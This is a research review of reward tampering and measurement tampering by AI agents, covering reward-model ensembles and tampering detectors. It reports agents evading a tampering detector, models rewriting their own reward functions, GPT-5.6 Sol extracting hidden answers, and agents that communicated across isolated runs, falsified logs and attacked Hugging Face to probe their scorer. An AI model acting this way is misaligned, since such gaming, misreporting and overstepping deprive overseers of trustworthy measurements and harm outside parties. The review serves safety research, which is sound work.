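Their small example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. In both states, the agent receives the report that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If that report were false, both states would have to be corrupt, so it must be true. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would see only a 0 in the first state and a 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1.

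The example has only two reports on each reward, while the theorem requires three. It works because the reports agree. If they differed on the first state, the agent would know that one was false but not which one. As with sensors, detecting one corruption takes two reports and correcting it takes three.

Whether real feedback can meet the condition depends on its source. Everitt and colleagues think stories could, since they can describe any state and an agent may come across them in many states. A supervisor's careful evaluations could too, if the agent receives them in the laboratory. Learning by watching a person act is less secure, because the person's actions mostly reveal the rewards of nearby states. In one of their examples, the agent misperceives a person's action in a single state, concludes that the person prefers that state, and stays there.

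### Asking about an action the agent did not take

A majority vote needs several reports on each reward. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) instead uses a single source of feedback, which the agent can tamper with, and changes what the agent asks for feedback on.

Their agents learn from *approval*, a supervisor's score for an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. Training can therefore raise the score at each step without regard to later scores. In ordinary approval learning, the score is for the same action the agent takes, so if that action inflates the score, training reinforces it.

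*Decoupled approval* works like this:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws a second action from the same policy, the *query*, and does not carry it out.
3. The supervisor scores the query. The score that arrives may be false because of the action in step 1.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely, depending on the score.

Uesato and colleagues assume that an agent's tampering adds the same amount to the score of every query, including queries about honest actions.

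In the paper's smallest example, the honest action has a true approval of 1 and tampering has 0, but tampering adds 10 to the received score. Let h be the probability that the agent tampers.

| Method | Average score for the honest action | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 1 + 10h | 10h |

With decoupled approval, the honest action is ahead by 1 however often the agent tampers.

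The general proof concerns policy gradient methods, which change the policy in proportion to the score times the gradient of log π(k), where π(k) is the probability of the query k. Because the action and the query are independent, the average effect of tampering is the average amount it adds to the score times the average of that gradient. The average gradient is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so tampering does not affect the expected change in the policy.

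Drawing the query independently at each step is not always enough. During periods when a Q-learning agent, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score, often tampered, it also often asked about tampering, so its estimate for tampering absorbed more of the inflated scores. Uesato and colleagues corrected this by making larger updates for queries the agent rarely asks. The corrected method favoured the honest action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 of 100 runs. The uncorrected method did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval in none.

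Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about tampering too strong for many real settings. It fails for a *self-aggrandizing* action, which raises only the scores of queries about itself. Suppose that in the example tampering adds 10 only when the query is about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability h, the honest action scores 1 and tampering scores 10h, so training favours tampering when h is above 0.1 and honesty when it is below. They suspect that guarantees may survive if such actions are rare enough at each step.

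### The REALab experiments

The group, at the AI laboratory DeepMind, tested these methods in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world described by Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020). In most simulators, nothing in the simulated world can interfere with the reward on its way to the agent. REALab instead stores the feedback in the positions of two blocks, which the agent can push or carry. Moving one block falsifies only the next reading, while moving the other falsifies all later ones.

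In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The supervisor was a neural network trained on the task with secure rewards, and it added no penalty for tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
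|---|---|---|
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is a baseline for accidental tampering. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that figure. Ordinary approval also helped a lot, because short-sighted training gave the agent no reason to walk over to the blocks, but the agent still tampered when collecting apples happened to bring it close to them.

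Uesato and colleagues used a neural network to detect tampering. The detector penalised the agent and could end an episode. It fired in 98 per cent of episodes when tested on a tampering agent that had not trained against it. An agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. This is similar to a sensor attacker staying below an alarm threshold.

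In another task, where the supervisor did penalise tampering, approval agents tampered in at most 3 per cent of episodes with or without decoupling, compared with 68 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. Short-sighted training and a good supervisor may therefore sometimes be enough to keep tampering rare.

The experiments used an accurate simulated supervisor and about 100 million steps of experience per agent. Human approval would be far more expensive. Decoupling also makes the supervisor's job harder, because the supervisor must judge the queried action without seeing what it would have led to.

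### What later work found

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep approval and short-sighted training but do not require a separate query. They reward each action for its immediate result and for how much an overseer judges it to improve future prospects, and training ignores all later rewards. They prove that at each step the agent has an incentive to influence that step's reward, but none to influence later states or rewards.

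In one of their experiments, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write test cases that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with their method earned less measured reward but wrote much better code. In a grid world, ordinary training taught the agent to block a camera so that it could score twice, and their method did not. However, the problem could return when the overseer based approval on what happened after the action.

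*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested what happens when an agent sets its own observed reward. Two small language models did a task and then graded their own answers. When the grade was the reward, one model's reward for one-sentence summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When the reward was an external measure of quality, accuracy reached about 0.20.

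The models overrated their summaries by 0.92 when their self-assigned grades affected the reward, and by about 0.55 when the grades had no effect on it. Much of the inflation was therefore overconfidence that did not depend on the reward. On arithmetic, one model inflated its grades and still got about 75 per cent of the answers right, so a model can tamper with its grades and also do the task.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, describes the evidence on reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend) as a consistent but weak positive signal. One of the two studies behind this judgement, from 2024, trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models then sometimes rewrote their own reward functions without having been trained to. They did this less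 than 1 per cent of the time in new environments, but neither retraining nor harmlessness training eliminated the behaviour.

According to the review, the training sequence is artificial, and the main uncertainty is whether models would behave this way under natural conditions. The low rate gives little reassurance about later models, since Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to become more likely as agents become more capable.

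### Who falsifies the reward, and who needs the truth

These results cover three situations, and a guarantee for one may be useless in another.

| Situation | Source of the false reward | Who tries to find the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest learner | A bug, a faulty sensor or a mistaken supervisor | The agent |
| Outside attacker | An intruder in the developers' systems | The agent and its developers |
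| Tampering policy | The agent | The developers |

The learnability theorem assumes a learner that pursues the true reward. An agent that maximises the observed reward could learn from decoupled feedback that standing in the shower is worthless and still do it, because the observed reward there is high.

The case of an outside attacker is closest to the original sensor problem. The agent and its developers are on the same side, and the majority argument still works if the attacker can falsify the reports in at most q states.

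A policy can tamper without intending to deceive anyone. The REALab agents moved the blocks because training had reinforced doing so. The developers still have to estimate the agent's performance from a record that it can alter. Decoupled approval partly fits this situation because it does not assume an honest policy. It assumes only that the training program runs as written, and its guarantee concerns what training will reinforce.

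### Which assumptions survive when the agent is the attacker

Both the sensor theorem and the learnability theorem assume a limit on how much of the data is false. For an AI agent, that limit depends on what the agent can reach from the computer it works on, and a single change may falsify many reports.

Suppose an agent has N states, and in each of them it can receive a report on every state. In one state it can also permanently edit the program that delivers the reports. The model must then count each state twice, once before the edit and once after, which gives 2N states, of which about N may be corrupt. The theorem requires reports from more than twice as many states as may be corrupt, and there are only 2N. One edit therefore breaks the guarantee, unless the developers can tell which reports came before it and treat those as safe. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to handle corruption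 that the agent's actions can change.

The sensor model also assumes a fixed set of attacked sensors. An agent can change a file between steps, and if it keeps exploring its computer, it may keep finding more to change until the total exceeds the limit.

Most of the sensor results also assume an honest controller. Here the agent is the controller, and if the record of its actions is on a machine it can alter, that record may be false too. The learnability proof assumes the agent visits every state and collects all the reports. An agent that earns more from a false reward has no reason to visit the states where it would receive contrary reports.

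Finally, a corrupt reward MDP has nothing like the plant model that lets a wheel-speed sensor help check a position receiver. Any combination of rewards is possible, so one state's reward is no evidence about another's, and all redundancy has to come from repeated reports on the same state.

The impossibility arguments need none of these assumptions, so they hold whoever did the tampering.

### Why the covert attack is the closest match

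A tampering policy can act on the world and alter the record of what happened, like the covert attacker who controls both the heater and the thermometer. That attacker needs an accurate model of the plant, but an agent may need to know much less. If developers reward a coding agent whenever all the tests pass, every success produces the same record, and the agent only has to reproduce it.

A test signal can fail here for the same reason as in a plant. Suppose the developers check their grading program by submitting code that they know is broken. They will detect the tampering if the agent has changed the program to pass everything, but not if the agent has changed it to pass only the agent's own code, because the broken code will still fail. A self-aggrandizing action defeats decoupled approval in the same way.

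The match is imperfect because a covert attack stays hidden only if the attacker falsifies every reading that the action affects. Broken code may cause failures in many places, and users may complain to people the agent cannot influence. But such evidence can be expensive to obtain. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a trading firm and subtly changes the function that calculates its profit. The owners could expose the error by selling all the firm's assets, but doing this regularly would cost too much.

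### Blocking the agent's reach or removing its incentive

One reply is to put the reward channel where the agent can't reach it, which is already common practice. Simulators compute rewards outside the simulated world, and robots often work in areas separated from the computers that calculate their rewards. Such a channel is like a safe sensor, so it no longer matters how many other channels the agent can falsify.

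Isolation becomes harder as tasks involve more of the world. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The user is part of the world the assistant acts in, so the assistant could raise its ratings by steering the user towards addictive games and other easily satisfied preferences. Training only on data collected before the agent acts would prevent this, but they expect real systems to alternate between collecting data and learning, which would make it possible again.

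A supervisor could also score each action before the agent carries it out, so that the action cannot affect its own score. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical because a person has to be available at every step.

The other reply is to train the agent in a way that gives it no incentive to tamper, as decoupled approval and short-sighted training try to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises related theoretical work by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, who use causal diagrams to show when an agent has such an incentive and which designs remove it. In one design, the agent judges every plan by its current reward function, so the higher rewards a rewritten function would give don't count in favour of rewriting it.

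Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prevent a single action that misleads the overseer, and that it stops the agent from learning good strategies the overseer does not understand. They also note that the method removes the incentive to tamper that reinforcement learning would create, but the agent might still tamper because of goals or habits it acquired in other ways.

Africa and Ting add that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether developers deploy it, even if the grades have no effect on its reward. The sensor theorem holds whatever the attacker's motives are. So developers who rely on removing the incentive still need some measurement the agent cannot reach, at least to check whether the training worked.

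## Are several reward signals as good as several independent sensors?

Developers can judge the same work in several ways. For a coding agent, they could run automated tests, ask people to rate the result, read the log of what the agent did, or score the result with a *reward model*, a neural network trained on human comparisons of answers to predict which answers people would prefer. If these signals behaved like the three gauges on the tank, the majority verdict would be right whenever fewer than half of them were false.

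The sensor theorem requires only that no more than s sensors give false readings; their errors need not be statistically independent. Corruption with a common cause can exceed that limit, as it did on the yacht. Among graders, this can happen even without an attacker, because graders trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

### What a shared flaw does to a majority vote

Suppose five graders each give the wrong verdict 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are, which has the probability

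10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 per cent. Now add a flaw that fools all five in 5 per cent of cases. The majority is then wrong in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8 per cent of cases. More graders remove the independent errors but not the shared ones:

| Number of graders | Majority wrong, independent errors only | Majority wrong, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
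| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.1% |

Part of the difference arises because the flaw also makes each grader worse. But even if each grader's total error rate stays at 10 per cent, with the shared flaw causing half of its errors, a majority of five is wrong 5.1 per cent of the time. Testing the graders one at a time would show nothing unusual.

Training makes matters worse because it favours whatever scores well. Suppose an agent writes 20 bad answers and submits the one with the most votes. The chance that at least one of the 20 wins a majority is 16 per cent if the graders' errors are independent, and 70 per cent if the graders share the flaw. Developers could send the winning answer to five new graders, who would reject nearly all the answers that had won by luck, but new graders with the same flaw would pass every answer that exploits it.

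### Five reward models that differ by chance

Training against a single reward model often leads to *overoptimisation*, where the reward model's score keeps rising but the true quality of the answers rises for a while and then falls. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether a group of reward models (an ensemble) prevents this. They trained five on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

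To have a known truth, they used a much larger reward model in place of human judges. It labelled the training pairs, and in some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They combined the five scores in three ways:

- the mean;
- the minimum;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises answers the five disagree about.

The sensor theorem covers attackers who push readings in either direction, but an agent gains only from scores that are too high. Taking the minimum score protects against this inflation as long as one grader is honest, because the minimum never exceeds that grader's score. However, a single grader who scores too low then determines the result. If five graders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good answers, independently, a rule that requires all five to approve rejects 41 per cent of good answers.

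In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the one with the best combined score was selected. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved true quality by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the scores led to overoptimisation, but the other two rules did not.

In reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced overoptimisation. They eliminated it when Coste and colleagues also added a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably hurt performance.

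This experiment is good evidence that an ensemble cancels errors that arise by chance in training. It provides little evidence about errors in the labels, because it treated the larger model's judgments as correct. If that model had scored long answers above correct ones, the experiment would have counted long answers as better.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a single network with three separate scoring layers reached a true reward similar to that of three separate reward models trained from different seeds. The single network takes less compute, but the similar result may also mean that the three separate models were not very independent.

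### Mistakes that every member made

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied an earlier stage of training. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, and therefore also in the sample of text they learned from. For each task, the researchers then trained five reward models from each language model, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

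The reward models were almost interchangeable on ordinary data. The largest ones agreed with human preferences on about 71 per cent of pairs of Reddit post summaries, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But these tests had not shown how the models would behave on unusual answers. When two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, both on summaries and on a helpful assistant's replies.

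The researchers then compared ensembles of five. They used each to pick the best of several summaries, and measured how often the result beat one from the original language model:

| Grader | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

The first ensemble cut the share of losses by about a seventh and the second by about a third. But reinforcement learning still found answers that all the members overrated. After training against the ensemble with different pretraining, about half of the assistant's replies contained lists, compared with 8 per cent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that contains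 few claims is rarely wrong.

Some of these habits started with the human raters. The summaries they preferred were slightly longer and copied slightly more than those they rejected. All the reward models learned this small preference, and training exaggerated it far beyond anything in the data. A majority vote among the raters would not have removed it either. If five raters each mislabel a quarter of pairs at random, the vote reduces the error to about 10 per cent, but it keeps any preference they share.

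Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well for borderline answers but not for answers far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Training pushes a language model towards these distant answers.

The judge that produced the percentages above was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so it may have shared the flaw. When the researchers used a different language model that had not been trained on those comparisons as the judge, they measured more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning. So the evaluation, like the training, needed a separate source of evidence.

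### Where unlike graders helped

In these experiments, graders that differed more worked better together. Later research has looked for ways to make them differ without much extra computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes work that added small trainable parts to a shared network (LoRA, a common method of adapting large models) and found this more effective against reward hacking than separate scoring layers alone. Other designs combine specialised reward models and choose among them according to the prompt. All of these designs still learn from preference data, so they may keep any bias in that data.

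Combining a test score with a log is a bigger change, because the log contains evidence that the score does not. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used another AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. This review detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) increasingly analyses transcripts as well as task results. These transcripts include the instructions, the model's commentary and reasoning, the tools it used and what they returned. When a program passes its tests because the model found the answers, the transcript looks suspicious even though the score is good.

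Test results and transcript review can help without a majority vote. A transcript that shows a solution copied from a hidden file outweighs any number of passed tests, because the copying explains why they passed. A clean transcript is weaker evidence, since the reviewer may have missed something.

Open-ended work offers fewer kinds of evidence. Nobody can run an automatic test on a philosophical argument or a proposed research direction, so the graders have to be people or models that imitate human judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models did worse than humans when METR had them score philosophical arguments. If several such models voted alongside a human grader, the majority verdict could be worse than the human's alone.

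### One model, three estimates

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on how corrupted readings are treated. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using any strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

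| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first row uses METR's standard method. That method would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a rival model from Anthropic, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The figure in the last row is about 24 times higher and, METR says, far outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably.

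Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have. Leaving out the false data, as an estimator would if it knew which sensors were false, seems better but works only if the remaining data still determine the answer. Here it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a capable model, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide.

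Even the lowest figure may be too high, because METR could correct only for the cheating it detected, and any it missed counted as success. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The other benchmarks may also be less independent than they look, since a model that tends to cheat on one may cheat on others.

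Better tasks would help. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It also removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because they were confusing, easy to game or wrongly scored. Five months later, GPT-5.6 Sol was still finding ways to cheat on the revised suite. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) stated in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the November update added longer and more open-ended tasks.

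### How many channels agents reached

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence of how many signals capable agents try to falsify. A group of agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and concluded that the agents attacked the company mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

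In their reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would compare the final answer with the correct one and check the transcript to see whether the agent had found the answer in the intended way. Within hours, they had a general method of producing correct final answers. They then spent days on the second check, looking for ways to alter the tested software, the scoring or the record.

This gives some support for redundancy, because the agents expected a second check and so did not simply submit the answers they had. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not implemented that check. But the agents still tried to cheat. Expecting the check gave them a reason to tamper with more things, and the attack on an outside company grew out of that effort. More checks may therefore make cheating harder but also lead a persistent agent to tamper with more systems.

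The agents had limited success in falsifying the records. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all small, easily noticed tests. The agents also changed some logs within their reach, but the transcripts did not come from these logs. The investigators did not see any agent alter the transcripts' source between 7 and 13 July, the period they covered. Counting the other logs as evidence too would have been a mistake, because only the source was out of the agents' reach.

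The incident also weakens the assumption that separate runs give independent evidence. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A weakness that one agent finds can then falsify the scores of hundreds, and averaging those scores would not remove the shared error.

Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so the incident does not show how often agents would look for ways to cheat in ordinary work. Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of their analysis because there were too many long transcripts for people to read in the time available.

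### When two checks count as two

Two reward signals count as independent if no single action by the agent and no single mistake by the developers can falsify both. As in the earlier rule for physical sensors, all the signals that one cause can falsify form one group, and each group counts as one signal.

| Signals | A single cause that could falsify them all |
|---|---|
| Several reward models | A preference in their shared training data |
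| Many tests for one program | A leak of the expected results |
| Ratings from several people | An error that none of them can notice |
| Several logs | Permission to edit the place that stores them |

Developers can measure part of the overlap. If n graders have equally noisy scores and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. With ρ = 0.5, five graders are worth about 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than two.

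A low correlation does not prove that graders are independent, however. In the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank answers as training went on, yet they still shared the preference for long summaries. The correlation averages over all answers, while an agent needs only one kind that every grader overrates. A more demanding test is to collect bad answers that one grader passes and measure how many of them the others also pass. If two graders each pass 10 per cent of bad answers and their errors are independent, the second should pass only 10 per cent of those the first passed. If it passes 60 per cent, the two graders are much closer to one check than two.

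Developers can also keep one grader out of training and use it only to measure the result. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained two reward models on separate parts of the preference data and used only one to train the language model. Their scores diverged as the language model moved away from its starting point, which gave a warning. But both reward models had the same pretraining, so the gap probably understated the problem. A held-out grader also gradually becomes less useful if developers keep choosing models that it scores highly, because this is a slower form of training against it.

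Suppose developers evaluate a coding agent with five reward models, a panel of human raters, a test suite and a log. The reward models learned from the same raters, and the tests and the log are on a computer that the agent can edit. The eight signals therefore form only two groups, which is enough to detect that one group is false but not to identify which one. If the developers move the log to a machine that the agent cannot write to, there are three groups. That is enough to reach the right answer even if one group is false, provided that each group can establish by itself whether the agent did the task.

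## Can tampered measurements be recognised without a physical model?

A monitor for a physical plant can catch false readings because a model predicts the true ones. Developers who reward a coding agent for passing tests have no such prediction. To predict the results of untampered tests, they would need to know whether the code works, which is what they ran the tests to find out. If the goal is that "the user was helped", they cannot even define the state they want to estimate.

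### Learning from honest examples

Examples in which nobody tampered can partly replace a model. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, use them to detect *measurement tampering*, in which an AI system alters measurements so that they show a good outcome that did not occur. Each of their examples has a text describing a situation or a series of actions, several yes-or-no measurements of the outcome, and a true answer. The examples come in two sets:

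- In the *trusted set*, people understand the actions well enough to rule out tampering, so every measurement matches the true answer.
- In the *untrusted set*, some measurements are false, and the detector never receives the true answers during training.

This imitates a plausible way of building an agent. Developers first train it to copy human demonstrations, which they understand. They then improve it with reinforcement learning, after which its actions may be too complicated for them to understand.

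The detector has to separate real successes from fakes among the examples in which every measurement is positive. Roger and colleagues score it by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

A detector that received only the measurements could not score above 0.5, because the measurements are the same in both groups. The text makes the task possible because it describes the actions themselves. The detector is therefore like a monitor that receives data on the heat actually delivered to the room as well as the thermometer reading.

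| Dataset | Text | Measurements | How a fake arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it | Whether the contents are shiny enough, are hard enough and print as "Diamond" | The diamond is gone, but a hard rock and altered code give the right results |
| Generated stories | A story about an AI that must earn a profit by a deadline | What an auditor finds on the bank's website, by calling the bank and by checking transactions | The AI plans a fake website, fake calls and fake records |
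| Text properties | A passage and a list of rules for revising it, each with a condition | Whether the revised passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The last rule's condition does not hold, but other rules add similar material |
| Function correctness | A programming task, 5 to 10 tests and a program | Whether each test passes | The program passes every test but is wrong |

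Roger and colleagues did not train an AI to tamper. They made the fakes for the diamond dataset by combining code templates, 76 of which could produce a fake and 29 of which could not. For the stories, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the text and labelled both what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there, so the labels used as ground truth are one model's judgements.

In the function dataset, the trusted examples are programs of at most four lines. One fake is a function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Nobody altered those tests, so this is closer to a case of weak tests than to tampering.

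### Finding the truth inside a predictor

All the detectors build on language models that the researchers trained to predict the measurements from the text. While predicting what a program will print, a model may work out that the diamond has gone. Its *activations*, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer, would then contain the truth. A *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the activations as its input, might extract it. The difficulty is training the probe without true answers for the untrusted set. Roger and colleagues tried several ways around this:

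- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains the probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict one another.
- *Dirtiness probing* trains it to separate trusted successes from apparent successes in the untrusted set, in the hope that fakes look stranger than real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes from the activations the direction that indicates whether all the measurements are positive, and trains the probe on the trusted set with what is left.
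- *Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the whole model on each individual measurement but withholds the combined verdict for apparent successes in the untrusted set. The model then has less opportunity to link signs of tampering to a positive verdict.

Probing for evidence of tampering trains a probe on failed tampering attempts, in the hope that it will also recognise successful ones. Suppose an AI tries to hack two cameras in a vault and succeeds with only one. The footage from the two cameras then disagrees, and this inconsistency serves as a residual. Detecting it requires no physical model of the vault, only the assumption that untampered cameras agree.

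On the diamond dataset, with a 350-million-parameter code model, this probe scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. All four methods beat the simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted set. Roger and colleagues say in one place that the results are close to those of a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that they are not.

The other datasets were harder:

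- On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best, but a probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect and no method came near it. Probes trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they tended to prefer the fakes.
- On text properties, probing for evidence and dirtiness probing beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers.
- On function correctness, nothing beat the baselines. The model was poor at predicting the test results in the first place, so its activations may have contained little to extract.

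The results on the last two datasets may be weak because failed tampering leaves no clear trace there. When a program passes four tests and fails one, the cause is usually an ordinary bug.

Even the good score on the diamonds may not reflect the models' knowledge of Python. The scores barely changed when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, so the models were probably finding statistical patterns in the generated data instead.

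#### What the probe actually learned

A variant of the story dataset exposed a more basic weakness. When Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would be inconsistent and whether there would be signs of tampering, probing for evidence failed. The probe had probably learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, rather than whether tampering had occurred. These are the same unless the tampering leaves no evidence for the auditor to find.

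Training an entire model from scratch on the same contradictory examples worked much better on this variant, with some versions scoring 0.9 to 0.95. So the probe failed partly because the model's earlier training on measurements had made it attend to what the auditor would see.

The fixed datasets are another weakness, because nothing in them adapts to the detector. An agent can learn to evade a detector it trains against, as happened in REALab. The probe also learns from contradictory measurements, and an agent rewarded for clean-looking measurements would produce few of them. Roger and colleagues suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, or deliberately training a copy of the agent to tamper in a safe environment.

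The method may also penalise the AI for protecting the cameras. If an outsider tries to hack them and the AI stops the attempt, a detector that looks for signs of attempted tampering can still find such signs, although the final footage is accurate.

Roger and colleagues expect detection to help mainly with concrete, short-term outcomes that people can measure in several ways. Their example is an AI that runs a power plant, which might trade electricity instead of generating it. Untampered meters would reveal that failure. An AI that does research badly on purpose could go undetected, because people may be unable to tell good intermediate results from bad ones even with untampered measurements. Whether a user was helped seems closer to the research case, since a satisfied user may have received bad advice.

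### Later detectors

Follow-up work has focused on whether a detector trained on easy cases still works on new ones. The trusted set alone cannot settle this, because "there is a diamond" and "every measurement indicates a diamond" fit it equally well and differ only when the measurements are faked.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) develops an approach suited to this ambiguity and tests it on the tampering datasets, among others. In outline, the method trains several classifiers that all fit the trusted examples but disagree on some of the new ones. For the vault, one classifier might follow the diamond and another the measurements. Someone still has to work out which is which, but carefully inspecting a few examples on which they disagree could be enough. Inspecting examples on which they agree would not help tell them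 apart.

The research group EleutherAI ran into a simpler problem. It trained a detector on easy examples and tested it on hard ones, using models that behave anomalously depending on whether the prompt contains the name Alice or Bob. A detector could get a perfect score by spotting the name. Real triggers would be much subtler, so the group replaced the two names with varied sets of names.

Another approach is to ask the AI model itself whether it has tampered. According to Anthropic, earlier lie detectors gave discouraging results, and those in one benchmark failed to generalise from one type of lie to another. Its researchers suspected that the detectors had been trained on lies the models would not have told by themselves. They therefore elicited a model's own lies in 12 settings and trained the same model to answer whether it had lied, using half the types of lie for training and the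 rest for testing. Tampering detectors need the same kind of test, because there may be no examples of the type of tampering developers most need to catch.

Reviewers can read the transcript of an agent's actions without looking inside the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a tool in which three AI models review each transcript and give every suspected problem a confidence from 1 to 10. NIST's reported results count a detection if the average confidence is at least 5. NIST also argues that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model meant to cheat.

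Transcript review works only while reviewers can follow what the agent did. Once an agent's plans become too complicated, nobody can interpret the evidence in the transcript.

### The vault whose camera is deceived

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, start from this situation. They imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. Its AI works in four steps:

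1. A trained *predictor* receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge some of the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their judgments.
3. A search program tries many sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted video gets the best judgment.
4. The vault carries out that sequence.

Some action sequences are far too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a robber, while another might let the robber take the diamond and make the camera show it still on its pedestal. Both lead to the same video, so a search based on the video has no basis for choosing the sequence that protects the diamond.

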